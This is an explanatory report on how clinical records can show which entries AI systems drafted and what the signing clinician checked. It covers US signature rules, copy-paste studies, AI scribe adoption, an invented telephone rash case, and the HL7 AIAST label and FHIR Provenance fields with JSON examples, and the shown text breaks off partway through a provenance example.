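# Recording AI authorship and human verification in clinical and institutional records

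## How clinical records are signed and where AI now writes

A clinical record is the file a hospital or practice keeps on each patient, containing visit notes, test results, orders, letters, messages and discharge summaries. Most of it is now stored in an electronic health record (EHR), the software clinicians use to read and write entries. Traditionally, a named person signs each entry and takes responsibility for its contents. In the past few years, AI systems have begun to draft many of these entries, so the signer may not have written any of the text. Police forces and social services face the same change in their reports and case files. Anyone who keeps such records has to decide how to record what the AI wrote and what the person did before signing.

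Clinicians write notes for several readers at once, and a false sentence can mislead any of them. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, Leung and Bajra, 2026) lists four aims of a chart note: to remind its writer, to inform colleagues, to serve as a legal and billing record, and to educate the patient, who can often read it. Researchers also mine records in bulk. A billing reviewer looks for evidence that a service took place, while a court may want to know what the clinician knew on a given day. The next doctor mostly wants to know what is wrong with the patient.

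An entry starts as a draft that its writer can change freely. Once a clinician signs it, it joins the permanent record with a name, date and time. If someone later finds a mistake, good practice is to add a visible correction and leave the original in place. CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), from the US agency that runs Medicare, advises that the date and author of any amendment be identifiable and the change "clearly and permanently denoted". Meanwhile, other people copy parts of the entry into their own notes or use it to write letters and summaries, and correcting the original does not correct those documents.

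### What a hospital signature means

A US federal regulation, 42 CFR 482.24(c), requires hospitals that take part in Medicare to keep records that justify the admission, support the diagnosis, and describe the patient's progress and response to treatment. Each entry must be legible, complete, dated and timed, and the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service must "authenticate" it, on paper or electronically.

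CMS's handbook for hospital inspectors, *Revised Appendix A, “Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals”* (2009), explains that last duty in detail. The hospital must have a way to identify the author of each entry. It must also require each author to take a specific action to verify that the entry is theirs, or that they are responsible for it, and that it is accurate. Nobody may lend a signature stamp or code to a colleague. The signature has its own date and time because the date on the document may not show when the person approved it. The hospital must also demonstrate how it prevents changes after approval.

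The guidance also bars physicians from authenticating an entry they cannot review, for example because nobody has transcribed it yet or the system cannot display it. It bars hospitals from counting an entry as authenticated merely because the physician has not rejected it within a set period. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) lists dozens of revised sections of the same handbook, but not the one containing this guidance.

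So the rule requires an identified person to deliberately sign a text that they could have read. It is harder to establish whether they did read it. An inspector can ask the hospital to demonstrate its security features and can confirm that the signature came after the text, but neither check shows how closely anyone read it.

For most of the rule's history this gap mattered less, because the signer had usually written or at least dictated the text. The *Joint Commission Standard on Electronic Signatures* (1999), from the main US hospital accreditor, assumed this when it had the *author* authenticate an entry to verify that it was complete and accurate. A physician who blogs as drtattvamnair writes in *Who Is the Author of a Clinical Note?* that a signature used to convey both that the signer was accountable for the note and that the signer had looked at this patient's situation and judged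 the contents to be true. In the physician's view, the first meaning is intact but the second has weakened.

The official texts allow that weakening. Under the 2009 guidance, a person can sign an entry either because they wrote it or because they are responsible for it, so the signer need not be the writer. The 2024 CMS payment manual describes a handwritten signature as a mark signifying "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation", and a person can accept an obligation without knowing much about the document's contents.

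### Writing and vouching came apart before AI

The author writes the content of a record, the verifier checks it, and the attester formally vouches for it. A doctor who writes a note by hand and signs it fills all three roles. Several older practices had already split these roles.

Dictation introduced a small separation between writing an entry and signing it. The physician spoke, a typist produced the text, and the physician signed the transcript. The ban on signing entries before they are transcribed addresses a problem specific to dictation.

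Human scribes further separated writing a note from signing it. A scribe sits in on the visit and writes the note, deciding what to include and how to phrase it. CMS does not require the scribe to sign, so the finished note may not show who wrote it. The treating clinician's signature alone indicates that the note "adequately documents the care provided", which is a lower bar than the inspectors' word, "accurate". Individual hospitals can set stricter rules. The University of Toledo requires the provider to sign every scribe's entry. It also lets medical students write up a patient's history, but the physician must review it with the patient, make any necessary edits, and add a comment confirming the review. Unlike a countersignature alone, the comment records that the physician checked the history.

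Copying had the largest effect. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined all 104 million notes that one Pennsylvania health system produced from 2015 to 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it fell within a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicated, and nearly half of the duplicated text came from a different author. Some of the overlap between authors may reflect shared templates, but the method misses paraphrase, so the researchers think they probably underestimated the total.

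A smaller study shows more clearly how copying affects accuracy. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, analyzed 60,127 progress notes from one intensive care unit. In notes by residents, the doctors in training who write most of the record there, 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from templates, and the resident had typed or dictated only 16%. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 of these notes with orders, medication records and imaging reports, and found at least one copy-related error in 86% of them. One note contained a statement, copied from two days before, that there was no new imaging, although the patient had had two scans in the past day.

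In 10% of the reviewed notes, the whole physical examination section came from another author. The resident may well have repeated the examination and found nothing changed, or may not have repeated it at all, and the note would look the same either way. The reviewer counted no errors in that section, perhaps because an examination, unlike a drug order, leaves nothing else in the chart to compare it with.

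The EHR in that unit, made by the market leader Epic, sorts every character of a note by origin, which let Grattan and colleagues measure copying. Hospitals thus had detailed data on where text came from before AI drafts became common. These data cannot show whether the signer read the copied lines and still agreed with them, which drtattvamnair argues is what a later reader most needs to know. Repeated copying can also mislead readers, since one observation copied nine times can look like ten doctors agreeing.

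A human scribe was present at the visit, and somebody did make most copied observations, even if long ago. But an AI draft may include observations that nobody made.

### What AI now writes

The most common tool is the AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A microphone records the conversation, and speech recognition produces a transcript that identifies each speaker. A large language model then drafts a note from the transcript, sometimes also drawing on the existing record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the approved text goes into the EHR. The software can also produce patient letters and referrals from the same recording. During drafting, the model selects, arranges and rewords material, and it can leave out something important or add a finding that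 nobody mentioned.

AI scribes partly replace the older shortcuts. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 emergency departments in one health system, associates AI scribes with less copied-forward text and faster note completion. It also points to a new duty for clinicians, who must review, edit and legally sign a machine's draft.

The best national figures for US hospitals come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analyzed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. In that survey, 77% of the hospitals used generative AI, which produces new text, up from 32% a year earlier. The American Medical Association polled 1,692 physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*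 (2026). The summary puts professional use of AI at over 80%, but the detailed results show that the 81% figure includes doctors who are only aware of AI in their practice, and that 72% had built at least one AI use into their work.

| What the AI writes | US hospitals, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) | US physicians, early 2026 (American Medical Association) |
|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 73% | 28%, including charts and billing codes |
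| Billing codes | 45% | Included in the row above |
| Messages to patients | 42% | 19% |
| Discharge documents | 34% | 30%, including care plans and progress notes |
| Chart summaries | 33% for nursing handoffs, 26% for transfers of care | 28% |

The two columns measure different things. A hospital counts as a user if it has the tool, however few of its clinicians use it, and neither survey shows what share of entries an AI drafted. Both surveys probably lag behind current practice. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey in which physicians' use of AI had risen sharply during the year. Use in Britain started lower. *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 general practitioners used AI scribes in August 2025 and another 39% intended to adopt one soon.

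In the hospital survey, 85% of hospitals with generative AI used tools from outside developers and 61% used tools from their EHR vendor, so one patient's chart may hold text from several unrelated systems.

AI software can also read a scanned letter or a PDF of laboratory results and file what it finds as structured data, such as a drug, a dose or a date. A misread dose then appears in the medication list beside values that people typed, with no odd phrasing to alert a reader.

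AI agents go beyond drafting and carry out steps in a record system themselves, such as writing an entry or placing an order. In October 2026 Epic released a feature that lets its agents look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). The company plans agent connections in both directions for 2027 (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*), and developers are already debating which tasks outside software may perform and who controls its access. Makers of AI scribes are also adding agents. *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) describes one that has extended its note-taking product into agents that perform tasks related to the visit. These are launches and plans, and there is little evidence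 of how much agents actually write. None of the hospital survey's sixteen categories of AI use covers writing by agents.

### A rash over the telephone

In an invented case, a patient phones a hospital's outpatient clinic about an itchy rash. The call has no video, and the patient sends no photograph. The patient tells the physician that the rash is on the left forearm, is red and flaky, and has no blisters. An AI scribe listens to the call and drafts a note. Under the heading for physical examination, the draft describes a red, scaly patch on the left forearm, without blisters and not tender to the touch.

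Nobody examined the patient. Most of that finding is the patient's own description, rewritten as something the physician saw. The part about tenderness has no source, because tenderness never came up. The physician has another call waiting and signs the note twenty seconds after opening it. The software uses the same recording to draft a referral letter to a dermatologist. The letter repeats the finding as the result of an examination, and the physician sends it.

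The note meets every requirement of the hospital rule except accuracy. It is legible, dated and timed. The physician could see the text and took a specific action to approve it, under his or her own login, after the software had created it. An inspector would suspect an error only after noticing that the visit took place by telephone. If the physician spots the mistake next week and amends the note, the letter in the dermatologist's files will still contain the mistake.

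A good record of this call would show the dermatologist, or anyone else who opens the chart later, what the AI produced, what the physician checked and against what, and who is responsible for the entry as it stands. The signature names the person responsible, although how a court would divide the blame among physician, hospital and software maker is a separate matter. It doesn't show what the AI produced or what the physician checked, so the dermatologist can only guess.

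## Labeling the content an AI produced

An AI label is a machine-readable mark showing that an AI produced or changed an entry or part of one. If the referral letter in the rash case had carried a label, the dermatologist would at least have known that software drafted it. The owner of a record system has to decide what counts as AI involvement and how much text each label should cover before the system can apply labels. These decisions are harder than adding the labels, which takes a few lines of code.

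### What counts as AI involvement

Software can affect a note in several ways, each with its own typical error. Speech recognition can get a drug name wrong. A language model that rewords a sentence can change its meaning, for example by turning a patient's description of a rash into an examination finding. A summary can leave out an important detail. Coding software can choose a wrong diagnosis or billing code that looks as valid as the right one. A model that drafts a whole note can make most of these mistakes at once, and it also determines what the note includes.

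HL7 is the organization that writes the main standards for exchanging health data. Its guide to recording AI use, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, counts as AI "any computer-based logic that touches health data" in a way that might affect later confidence in the data. Its examples include summarizing notes, interpreting images and picking out medical concepts in a text. By this definition, a dose calculator with fixed rules could count as AI, while a spelling checker probably wouldn't. The broad definition is defensible because a faulty rule can corrupt a chart as badly as a faulty language model can, but it also means that the same label covers very different events.

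One alternative is to grade the AI's involvement. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by someone working on the HL7 guide, describes a spectrum: an AI created the data alone, an AI suggested the data and a human approved it, or an AI helped a human who remained the main author. This scale conflates who wrote the text with who approved it. When an AI writes an entire note, the physician may check it line by line or never read it.

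Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, pulls these questions apart. The proposal is for academic writing, but it carries over to clinical notes fairly well. It gives each piece of text three separate ratings:

- **Form** is what happened to the wording after a first version existed. It runs from no change (F0) through corrections of spelling (F1) and grammar (F2) and local improvements in style (F3) to a restructuring of the whole text (F4).
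- **Generation** is how the text came into being. A human wrote it (G0), an AI completed phrases (G1), or an AI wrote it from a simple prompt (G2), a detailed prompt (G3), a back-and-forth conversation (G4) or a designed series of automated steps (G5).
- **Evaluation** is how anyone checked the result. The levels are no review (E0), automated checks only (E1), partial human review (E2), full human review (E3) and independent or multi-stage validation (E4).

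Applied to clinical entries, the ratings might look like this:

| What happened | Form | Generation | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician types a note, AI corrects the spelling, physician rereads it all | F1 | G0 | E3 |
| Physician types a note, AI reorders it, physician rereads half | F4 | G0 | E2 |
| AI scribe drafts a note, physician reads every line and changes nothing | F0 | G5 | E3 |
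| AI scribe drafts a note, physician signs it unread | F0 | G5 | E0 |
| AI files laboratory values from a PDF, and only a format check follows | F0 | G5 | E1 |

A single "AI-generated" label would mark the two AI scribe notes and the laboratory values the same way. But a later reader has good reason to trust the note the physician read in full more than the one signed unread, even if their wording is identical.

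The scheme has gaps when used in a clinic. It has no level for transcribed speech, where the software only writes down the physician's words, or for choosing a code from a list. An AI scribe can fill in the generation level automatically, because it has data on how the draft was made, but it can't fill in the evaluation level. The physician who signed the rash note after twenty seconds might honestly choose "partial review", while a system that set the level from the signature would record "full review".

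Xexéo acknowledges that extra categories take effort and can lead to inconsistency, fatigue and false precision. The scheme is supported by a single worked example, the article itself, so it is unclear whether two people would rate the same note the same way. A hospital probably shouldn't adopt all sixteen levels, but it is worth keeping the scheme's practice of recording how the text was produced separately from who checked it, and not inferring either from the other.

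### How much of an entry one label covers

A label can apply to a whole document, a section, a single data field or a sentence. Labels on whole documents are easy to apply and hard to get wrong, but one on the rash note would cast as much doubt on the patient's own account of the itching as on the invented examination. A label on the physical examination section would show the dermatologist which part to check. A label on the sentence about tenderness would be more precise, but sentence labels are the hardest to maintain. If the physician changes "not tender" to "slightly tender", the system needs a rule for whether the sentence still counts as AI-written.

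FHIR, the HL7 standard that health record systems use to store and exchange data, limits which parts of a record software can label. It divides data into small units called resources. An Observation, for instance, is a resource that holds one finding or measurement. Each resource has named elements, such as a date, a code or a piece of text. Software can label a whole resource or a single element, but it can't use this kind of label for one sentence inside an element. A note can therefore have a separate label for each section if the EHR stores the sections separately, but only one label if the note is stored as a single attached file.

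Labels on individual elements matter most for entries that several parties build up over time. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* gives the example of a care plan in which an AI may have influenced a few items and people wrote the rest.

### The HL7 label, step by step

The label is the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". HL7's code list defines it as marking data that an AI asserted, and counts decision-support tools and algorithms as AI. The same list has codes for data asserted by a clinician, a patient, a device and several other sources. AIAST is older than the guide. *Healthcare AI* (2024), an earlier post on the same blog, already recommended it, partly so that an AI reading a chart could tell new information from an earlier AI's output.

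Every FHIR resource has a metadata block, `meta`, containing a list called `security`. Software that applies the label writes AIAST into that list. The label belongs there because HL7 counts integrity, meaning whether data are complete, reliable and traceable, as part of security. The project also considered a neighboring list, `meta.tag`. According to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), a write-up of an August meeting with members of the project, they rejected it because AIAST already had a place in `meta.security` and programs would have had to check both lists. Another argument against `meta.tag` is that under the base standard, HL7's *Base Resource Definitions*, applications may ignore the list's contents when they interpret a resource.

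Version 1.0.0 of the guide requires AIAST on every resource that an AI influenced, even if the AI produced only one element. To show which element the AI produced, the software adds a second code, PROCESSINLINELABEL, to the `security` list to indicate that the resource contains further labels inside it. It then attaches AIAST to the element itself through an extension, FHIR's mechanism for adding information that a resource has no field for.

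The fragment below shows how the result could look for the examination finding in the rash note. It leaves out the patient, the date and the addresses that identify each code list.

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "meta": {
    "security": [
      { "code": "AIAST" },
      { "code": "PROCESSINLINELABEL" }
    ]
  },
  "status": "final",
  "code": { "text": "Skin examination" },
  "valueString": "Red, scaly patch on left forearm. No blisters. Not tender.",
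  "_valueString": {
    "extension": [
      {
        "url": "(address of the inline-sec-label extension)",
        "valueCoding": { "code": "AIAST" }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

A program that receives this resource first checks `meta.security`. AIAST there means that an AI influenced something in the resource, and PROCESSINLINELABEL means that the elements are worth checking for labels. The program then finds AIAST on `_valueString`, where FHIR's JSON format keeps extra information about the text in `valueString`. It can tell that the AI produced the finding and that the heading "Skin examination" came from elsewhere, in this case a template, but the labels don't show that the finding is false.

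HL7 calls the second code PROCESSINLINE on its requirements page but uses PROCESSINLINELABEL in its worked example. Software that searches for one exact string will miss the other.

A separate code, DICTAST ("Dictation asserted"), marks text that an algorithm produced from speech. The guide mentions that dictation software may itself use AI, but leaves out DICTAST. If a physician dictates a note and speech recognition types it, the guide's broad definition of AI suggests that the note needs AIAST, the same code as a note that a language model composed.

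One German implementation keeps the speech recognition output separate from the language model's suggestions. About ten doctors in two practices were using it by the time Malte Sussdorff of the software company cognovis described it at the August meeting. The system first saves the transcript as its own resource with a dictation label. It then removes identifying details and passes the text to a language model, which suggests structured entries for the doctor to approve. A reader who suspects an error can check the transcript for misheard words or compare the model's suggestion with it. The guide does not cover chains of several AIs, so other developers would have to work out their own arrangement.

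### From the ballot to version 1.0.0

HL7 put the guide to a ballot, its formal round of voting and comment, in January 2026. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025) announced the ballot the month before and said the guide would mark AI-influenced data and give details of the tool, its inputs and any human oversight. The ballot version let implementers choose between the label and a separate provenance record according to their needs, so a hospital could follow the guide without labeling anything.

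That freedom made AI involvement harder to detect for whoever received the data. In FHIR, a provenance record points to the entry it describes, but nothing in the entry indicates that the record exists. To detect AI involvement, a program would have had to search for a provenance record for every entry, usually finding none. John Moehrke, who co-chairs HL7's security group, made this argument at the August meeting and added that programs that do look for provenance records are probably special cases. Health Samurai reports that Moehrke had come to favor a mandatory label and said responses in the project's online discussion were almost universally in favor too. Sussdorff, whose product had used only provenance records, opened a ticket during the meeting to add AIAST.

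Version 1.0.0 reverses the earlier emphasis by making the label mandatory and the provenance record optional. HL7's reasons are that a label adds little data, needs no second query, and sits in the same place in every type of resource. Software must not treat a missing provenance record as a sign that no AI was involved.

The example in the ballot version shows why a fixed location helps. An AI had written the conclusion of a laboratory report, and HL7 had put the AIAST code on the conclusion but not on the report as a whole. A program that checked only the top of the resource would have missed the code. The example in version 1.0.0 has it in both places.

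HL7 does not appear to have formally published version 1.0.0 of the guide yet. The guide's front page still had a placeholder for the plain-language summary, and the page for the ballot version stated that HL7 had no current official version. The copy on HL7's build site is also marked "not an authorized publication", though all of HL7's automatic builds carry that notice. In August the team, nearly all unpaid, was aiming to publish the guide as a standard for trial use, which HL7 can still revise, and had not ruled out another ballot. A hospital that writes the guide into a contract should therefore name the exact version, because a system with no labels at all could have conformed to the January text.

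### What AIAST leaves out

AIAST doesn't show how much the AI did or whether a clinician reviewed the result. HL7's examples use the same code for an observation that an AI produced entirely, an appointment report that a clinician wrote with an AI's help, and an insurer's decision that an AI drafted and a human reviewer verified. Only the provenance record, if someone created one, distinguishes them.

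In the ballot version, HL7 tried to fix this with three extra codes: one for content that an AI reported, one for content that a clinician "reviewed and asserted" after an AI reported it, and one for content that an AI asserted based on a clinician's report. HL7 removed these codes in version 1.0.0, according to its list of changes, which gives no reason.

The code for clinician review would have been the most useful and the easiest to misuse. A record system would most likely have applied it automatically at signing, so the rash note would have been marked as clinician-reviewed after twenty seconds of attention. That is arguably worse than no mark, because it would have given the dermatologist a reason to stop asking.

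Some developers have defined their own codes. cognovis' *German Practice Management FHIR Profiles (R4)* (2026) has separate codes for AI-generated, AI-assisted, human-reviewed and human-approved content, which it ties to the transparency article of the EU's AI Act. These codes work well within one company's software, but a hospital elsewhere would not recognize them without a prior agreement. HL7's *Security Labels* also warns that each additional label makes it more expensive to move data between systems.

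A mark for human review can also go out of date. *Need rules for tags invalidated by an update*, an early HL7 change request by McKenzie, gives the example of a laboratory result that is corrected after a clinician has reviewed it. The mark remains, but nobody has reviewed the new value. McKenzie proposed letting servers change or remove such marks where they can determine that this is appropriate, and HL7 approved the proposal. A system therefore has to link each review to the exact version of the text that the person saw, which a label alone can't do.

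### Notes with several authors

Free-text notes are the hardest to label. A finished progress note may contain an AI draft, the physician's corrections, template headings and paragraphs copied from an earlier note. If the EHR stores all of this as one block of text, the guide provides only one label for the whole block.

The EHR often holds finer data, such as the character-by-character origins that Grattan and colleagues used, but the HL7 label cannot pass that detail to another hospital. Some developers give each extracted value a reference to the exact source text it came from. Sam Schifman, an engineer on the HL7 project, argued at the August meeting that such references belong in the provenance record because they would bloat the entry for readers who don't need them.

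A simpler fix is to change how the note is stored. If the history, examination and assessment are separate elements, the system can label each one, and physicians can write their assessment in a field that the AI doesn't touch. Clinicians might then see something like the small "AI assisted" marker that Sussdorff was building for the German product. It appears next to each affected field and opens the provenance record when the doctor clicks on it. However, "assisted" suggests that a person did most of the work, which can't be inferred from AIAST.

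### Labels that get lost

Labels tend to persist while an entry stays on one FHIR server. The base standard recommends that servers keep security labels when someone updates an entry, unless business rules require otherwise. Oracle's *Tag retention*, from the documentation for its FHIR software, describes keeping them by default even if the update omits them. This can be a problem for users who want to replace a label. In *TAG META.SECURITY HAPI FHIR*, Michele S (2025) asked how to do so on a widely used open-source server, which kept adding the new label to the old one, and was told that the standard recommends this behavior.

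Labels are more likely to be lost when data move to another system. The *Security Labels* page tells recipients to carry labels forward "as appropriate", and concedes that parties without a prior agreement might not recognize them. In *Security labels*, Mandel and Haas (2021) discussed similar labels for data that patients supply, and Mandel noted that EHRs are free to remove them downstream. Many hospitals also exchange data in older HL7 formats. *Healthcare AI* says those formats have a place for AIAST, but the guide doesn't yet explain how to use it there.

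AI text probably loses its label most often through copying. The label is stored in the original entry's metadata, so when a physician copies a paragraph into a new note, the label is lost unless the EHR can transfer it. Given how much duplicated text Steinkamp and colleagues found, AI text could spread quickly without its label. Printing and faxing also remove the label. If the rash letter reaches the dermatologist on paper, only a visible sentence in the letter can show that an AI drafted it.

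Before signing a contract, a buyer can check where the AI label disappears by sending a labeled entry to every connected system, editing it there, copying part of it into a new note, and exporting it as a PDF.

These losses limit what anyone can infer from an entry that has no label. HL7 calls the label the definitive way to determine that an AI was involved, but only for data that conform to the guide. The guide also relies on the producing system to declare its own AI use. An unlabeled note may come from a physician who typed every word, from an older AI scribe, or from a chatbot whose answer the physician pasted in without the EHR recording that an AI was involved.

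### Labels on nearly everything

Labeling too many entries can be as unhelpful as labeling too few. If an AI scribe drafts most of a clinic's notes, most of them will carry the AIAST label, and a single AI-chosen code is enough to add it to an entry that a person otherwise wrote. A physician then learns little from the label except that the clinic uses an AI scribe.

The effect on software could be more serious. HL7 suggests that some programs might filter out AI-influenced data, giving medication decision support and the training of new AI models as examples. Suppose 90% of a patient's notes carry the label and one of them contains the only mention of a penicillin allergy. A medication program that excludes labeled notes would avoid the AI's errors but also miss the allergy. Labeling individual elements reduces this problem because a program can exclude an AI-written conclusion and still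 use the rest of the report.

Another way to keep labels informative is to set a threshold. Xexéo cites a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini that researchers should have to disclose AI use only when it is intentional, significant and relevant to judging the work. By that standard, a hospital would label AI drafts, summaries and extracted values, but not spelling corrections. The HL7 guide allows some use of a threshold, because its definition covers only software that might affect confidence in the data. But it doesn't list which tools qualify, so two hospitals could label the same tool's output differently. A hospital should at least list the tools that trigger its label and share the list with anyone who receives its data.

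### Whether heavy editing should remove a label

When a physician rewrites an AI draft so thoroughly that few of its words remain, there are reasonable arguments for removing the AI label. The text is now mostly the physician's, the label may lead readers to doubt careful work, and physicians might edit more if thorough editing removed the label.

The argument for keeping the label is that editing an AI's wording may not change which topics it included or where it put them. A physician who improves every sentence may never notice that a topic is missing. Xexéo similarly argues that in academic writing, an AI may still have shaped the ideas in a text even if a human rewrites every sentence. In the rash case, the physician could rephrase the whole finding in better English and leave it under "Physical examination", where it doesn't belong. A rule that removed the label after, say, 80% of the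 words had changed would remove it from that note while the finding was still in the wrong section.

The HL7 guide leans toward keeping the label after editing. It requires the AIAST code on anything that an AI influenced in any way, and it sets no amount of editing that removes this requirement. In one of its examples, an appointment report keeps the code even though a clinician wrote it.

The most sensible practice is to keep the label on any entry that began as an AI draft, but to allow removing labels from single elements. If the physician replaces the AI's finding with one from an actual examination, the AI no longer has any part in that element, and the physician should remove its inline label. This should be a deliberate step, because software can count altered words but can't determine whether the new finding came from examining the patient.

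### Why detection and watermarks are poor substitutes

Hospital software can usually identify AI-produced text with certainty, because the AI scribe can record that it produced a draft at the moment it does so. Detection tools try to infer this afterward from the style of the writing. Xexéo cites reports and studies suggesting that AI use in academic papers is hard to detect reliably, and it is likely to be harder to detect in clinical notes, which are short, full of stock phrases and often a mixture of several people's text. HL7 puts detection outside the scope of its guide.

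A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's developer builds into its choice of words. Editing weakens the pattern, and a ten-word finding has little room for it. The C2PA standard instead attaches signed information about a file's origin. Xexéo considers this especially important for images and other media. For notes, it has the same weakness as the FHIR label, because the signed information stays behind when someone copies text out of the file.

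None of these methods can show whether a physician checked the text. Detection may still help somewhat to estimate how much unlabeled AI writing a large collection of notes contains, as researchers have estimated the share of AI-modified text in peer reviews. A hospital could learn from such an estimate that its staff are pasting in chatbot text, but the estimate would be weak evidence about any single note.

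## Linking an entry to the AI system and its human approver

An AI label shows only that an AI had a part in an entry. A reader needs a provenance record to find out which system it was, what information it had to work from and who approved the result. HL7's guide makes FHIR's resource for this, called Provenance, optional, but organizations that use it must follow the guide's AI Provenance profile, a set of extra rules for filling in the resource. The profile is quite good at identifying the software but much weaker at recording what the approving person did.

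### The provenance record, field by field

HL7's *StructureDefinition AI Provenance* defines the profile as it stood at the January ballot. The main fields are:

- `target` points to the entry, normally to one exact version of it. An extension can narrow this to a single element, either by its path or, where the element repeats, by its ID.
- `occurred` is when the AI did its work, as a moment or a period. `recorded` is when the system saved the provenance record.
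- `reason` contains the code AIAST, as the label does, so that programs can pick out the records that concern AI.
- `agent` lists everyone and everything that took part. At least one agent has to be an AI system. People and other systems appear as further agents.
- `entity` lists the material involved, such as the prompt, the model card and the patient data that the AI received.
- `signature` can hold a signature on the target.

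The profile requires the target, the recording time, the reason and the AI. It doesn't require a person, so a record can conform to the guide without naming anyone who approved the entry.

HL7 treats an AI as a device and describes it with the same resource it uses for a heart monitor or an infusion pump. Its current profile requires the device type to be "Artificial-Intelligence", and an extension gives the specific kind, such as a large language model. Most other details are optional. HL7's *StructureDefinition AI Device*, from the ballot version, lets developers leave out the maker, name, model number and date of manufacture. *EUAITransparencyIG* (2026), a draft European profile from July, adds the system's intended purpose and some of its regulatory documents.

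The version number matters most when something goes wrong, because a fault may affect only one release. An AI scribe usually has at least two version numbers worth recording, one for the application and one for the language model behind it, which may come from a different company. When either changes, the hospital should create a new Device resource. If it edits the old one, every earlier provenance record will point to a version that did not write the entry. The hospital also has to know about the change, so its contract should require the vendor to announce model updates.

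The prompt is the instructions and input the AI received. HL7 distinguishes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions and sometimes clinical guidelines, from the user prompt, which is often a template with patient data inserted. Software stores a prompt as a DocumentReference, FHIR's resource for files. This resource can sit inside the provenance record if the prompt was used once, or be stored separately so that many patients' records can point to it. FHIR doesn't allow a resource stored inside another to have its own security labels, so a prompt containing patient details is safer stored separately, where the hospital can restrict access to it.

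Developers should be careful about copying HL7's examples. The complete worked example, from the ballot version, gives the prompt the role `quotation` and the type code for a model card. The text of version 1.0.0 gives prompts the role `derivation` and has a separate type code for them. A program that looks for prompts by role or type could miss some of them.

The model card is also a DocumentReference. The guide supports two formats. The one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, combines structured fields with ordinary text. The one from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, uses XML with a PDF for human readers. A system can attach the card to the Device if the two always belong together, or to the provenance record if not. CHAI (2026) expects the cards to convey a model's purpose, version, performance and intended use, but the guide only specifies where the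 card goes. Although the AI in HL7's worked example is a large language model, the attached card describes a dataset for dividing images into regions. The card is a placeholder, but a real record with the same mismatch would still have all its fields in the right places.

### Where the model card comes from

Hospitals depend on vendors for the information in a model card. US federal rules have required some vendors to provide similar information, but that requirement is about to end.

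The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies EHR software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that from January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule required certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. These covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known risks, its training data, its performance, and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

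ONC then proposed cutting its certification program. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the proposed rule, would have removed 34 of the program's 60 criteria and revised seven, with one revision dropping the model card requirements entirely. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria but still drops the model card requirements. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date or carry out the associated risk management. The US Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives December 28, 2026 as the effective date, with a few parts of the rule following on January 1. The HTI-1 duties formally apply until then.

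ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. It also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments on the issue opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams. This seems right, because a list of training data is of little use to a doctor on a night shift but helps a committee choose between two products, and helps anyone who later compares the vendor's promises with the tool's performance. Many decision-support tools also fall outside the FDA's device review.

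The change may matter less for AI scribes than it appears. HTI-1 covered tools that support decisions, so a scribe that only drafts notes probably fell outside it. Either way, a US hospital that wants a model card now has to ask for one in the contract. Nonalgorithmic suggests turning the 31 attributes into contract terms that apply again at every model update. The vendor could provide the attributes in a CHAI card, which the hospital can link directly to its Device resources.

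### The record for the rash call

For the rash call, the hospital first needs a Device resource for the AI scribe. The fragments below leave out the patient and the addresses of the code lists.

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Device",
  "id": "scribe-4-2",
  "identifier": [{ "value": "scribe-client-01" }],
  "manufacturer": "Example Scribe Company",
  "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "Artificial-Intelligence" }] },
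  "version": [
    { "type": { "text": "application" }, "value": "4.2" },
    { "type": { "text": "language model" }, "value": "2026-10-01" }
  ]
}
```

The provenance record then links the finding to that device, the physician and the source material, following the pattern of HL7's worked example.

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [
    {
      "extension": [
        {
          "url": "(address of the targetPath extension)",
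          "valueString": "Observation.value"
        }
      ],
      "reference": "Observation/rash-exam/_history/1"
    }
  ],
  "occurredDateTime": "2026-11-12T10:13:50Z",
  "recorded": "2026-11-12T10:14:25Z",
  "reason": [{ "coding": [{ "code": "AIAST" }] }],
  "agent": [
    {
      "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "author" }] },
      "who": { "reference": "Device/scribe-4-2" }
    },
    {
      "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "verifier" }] },
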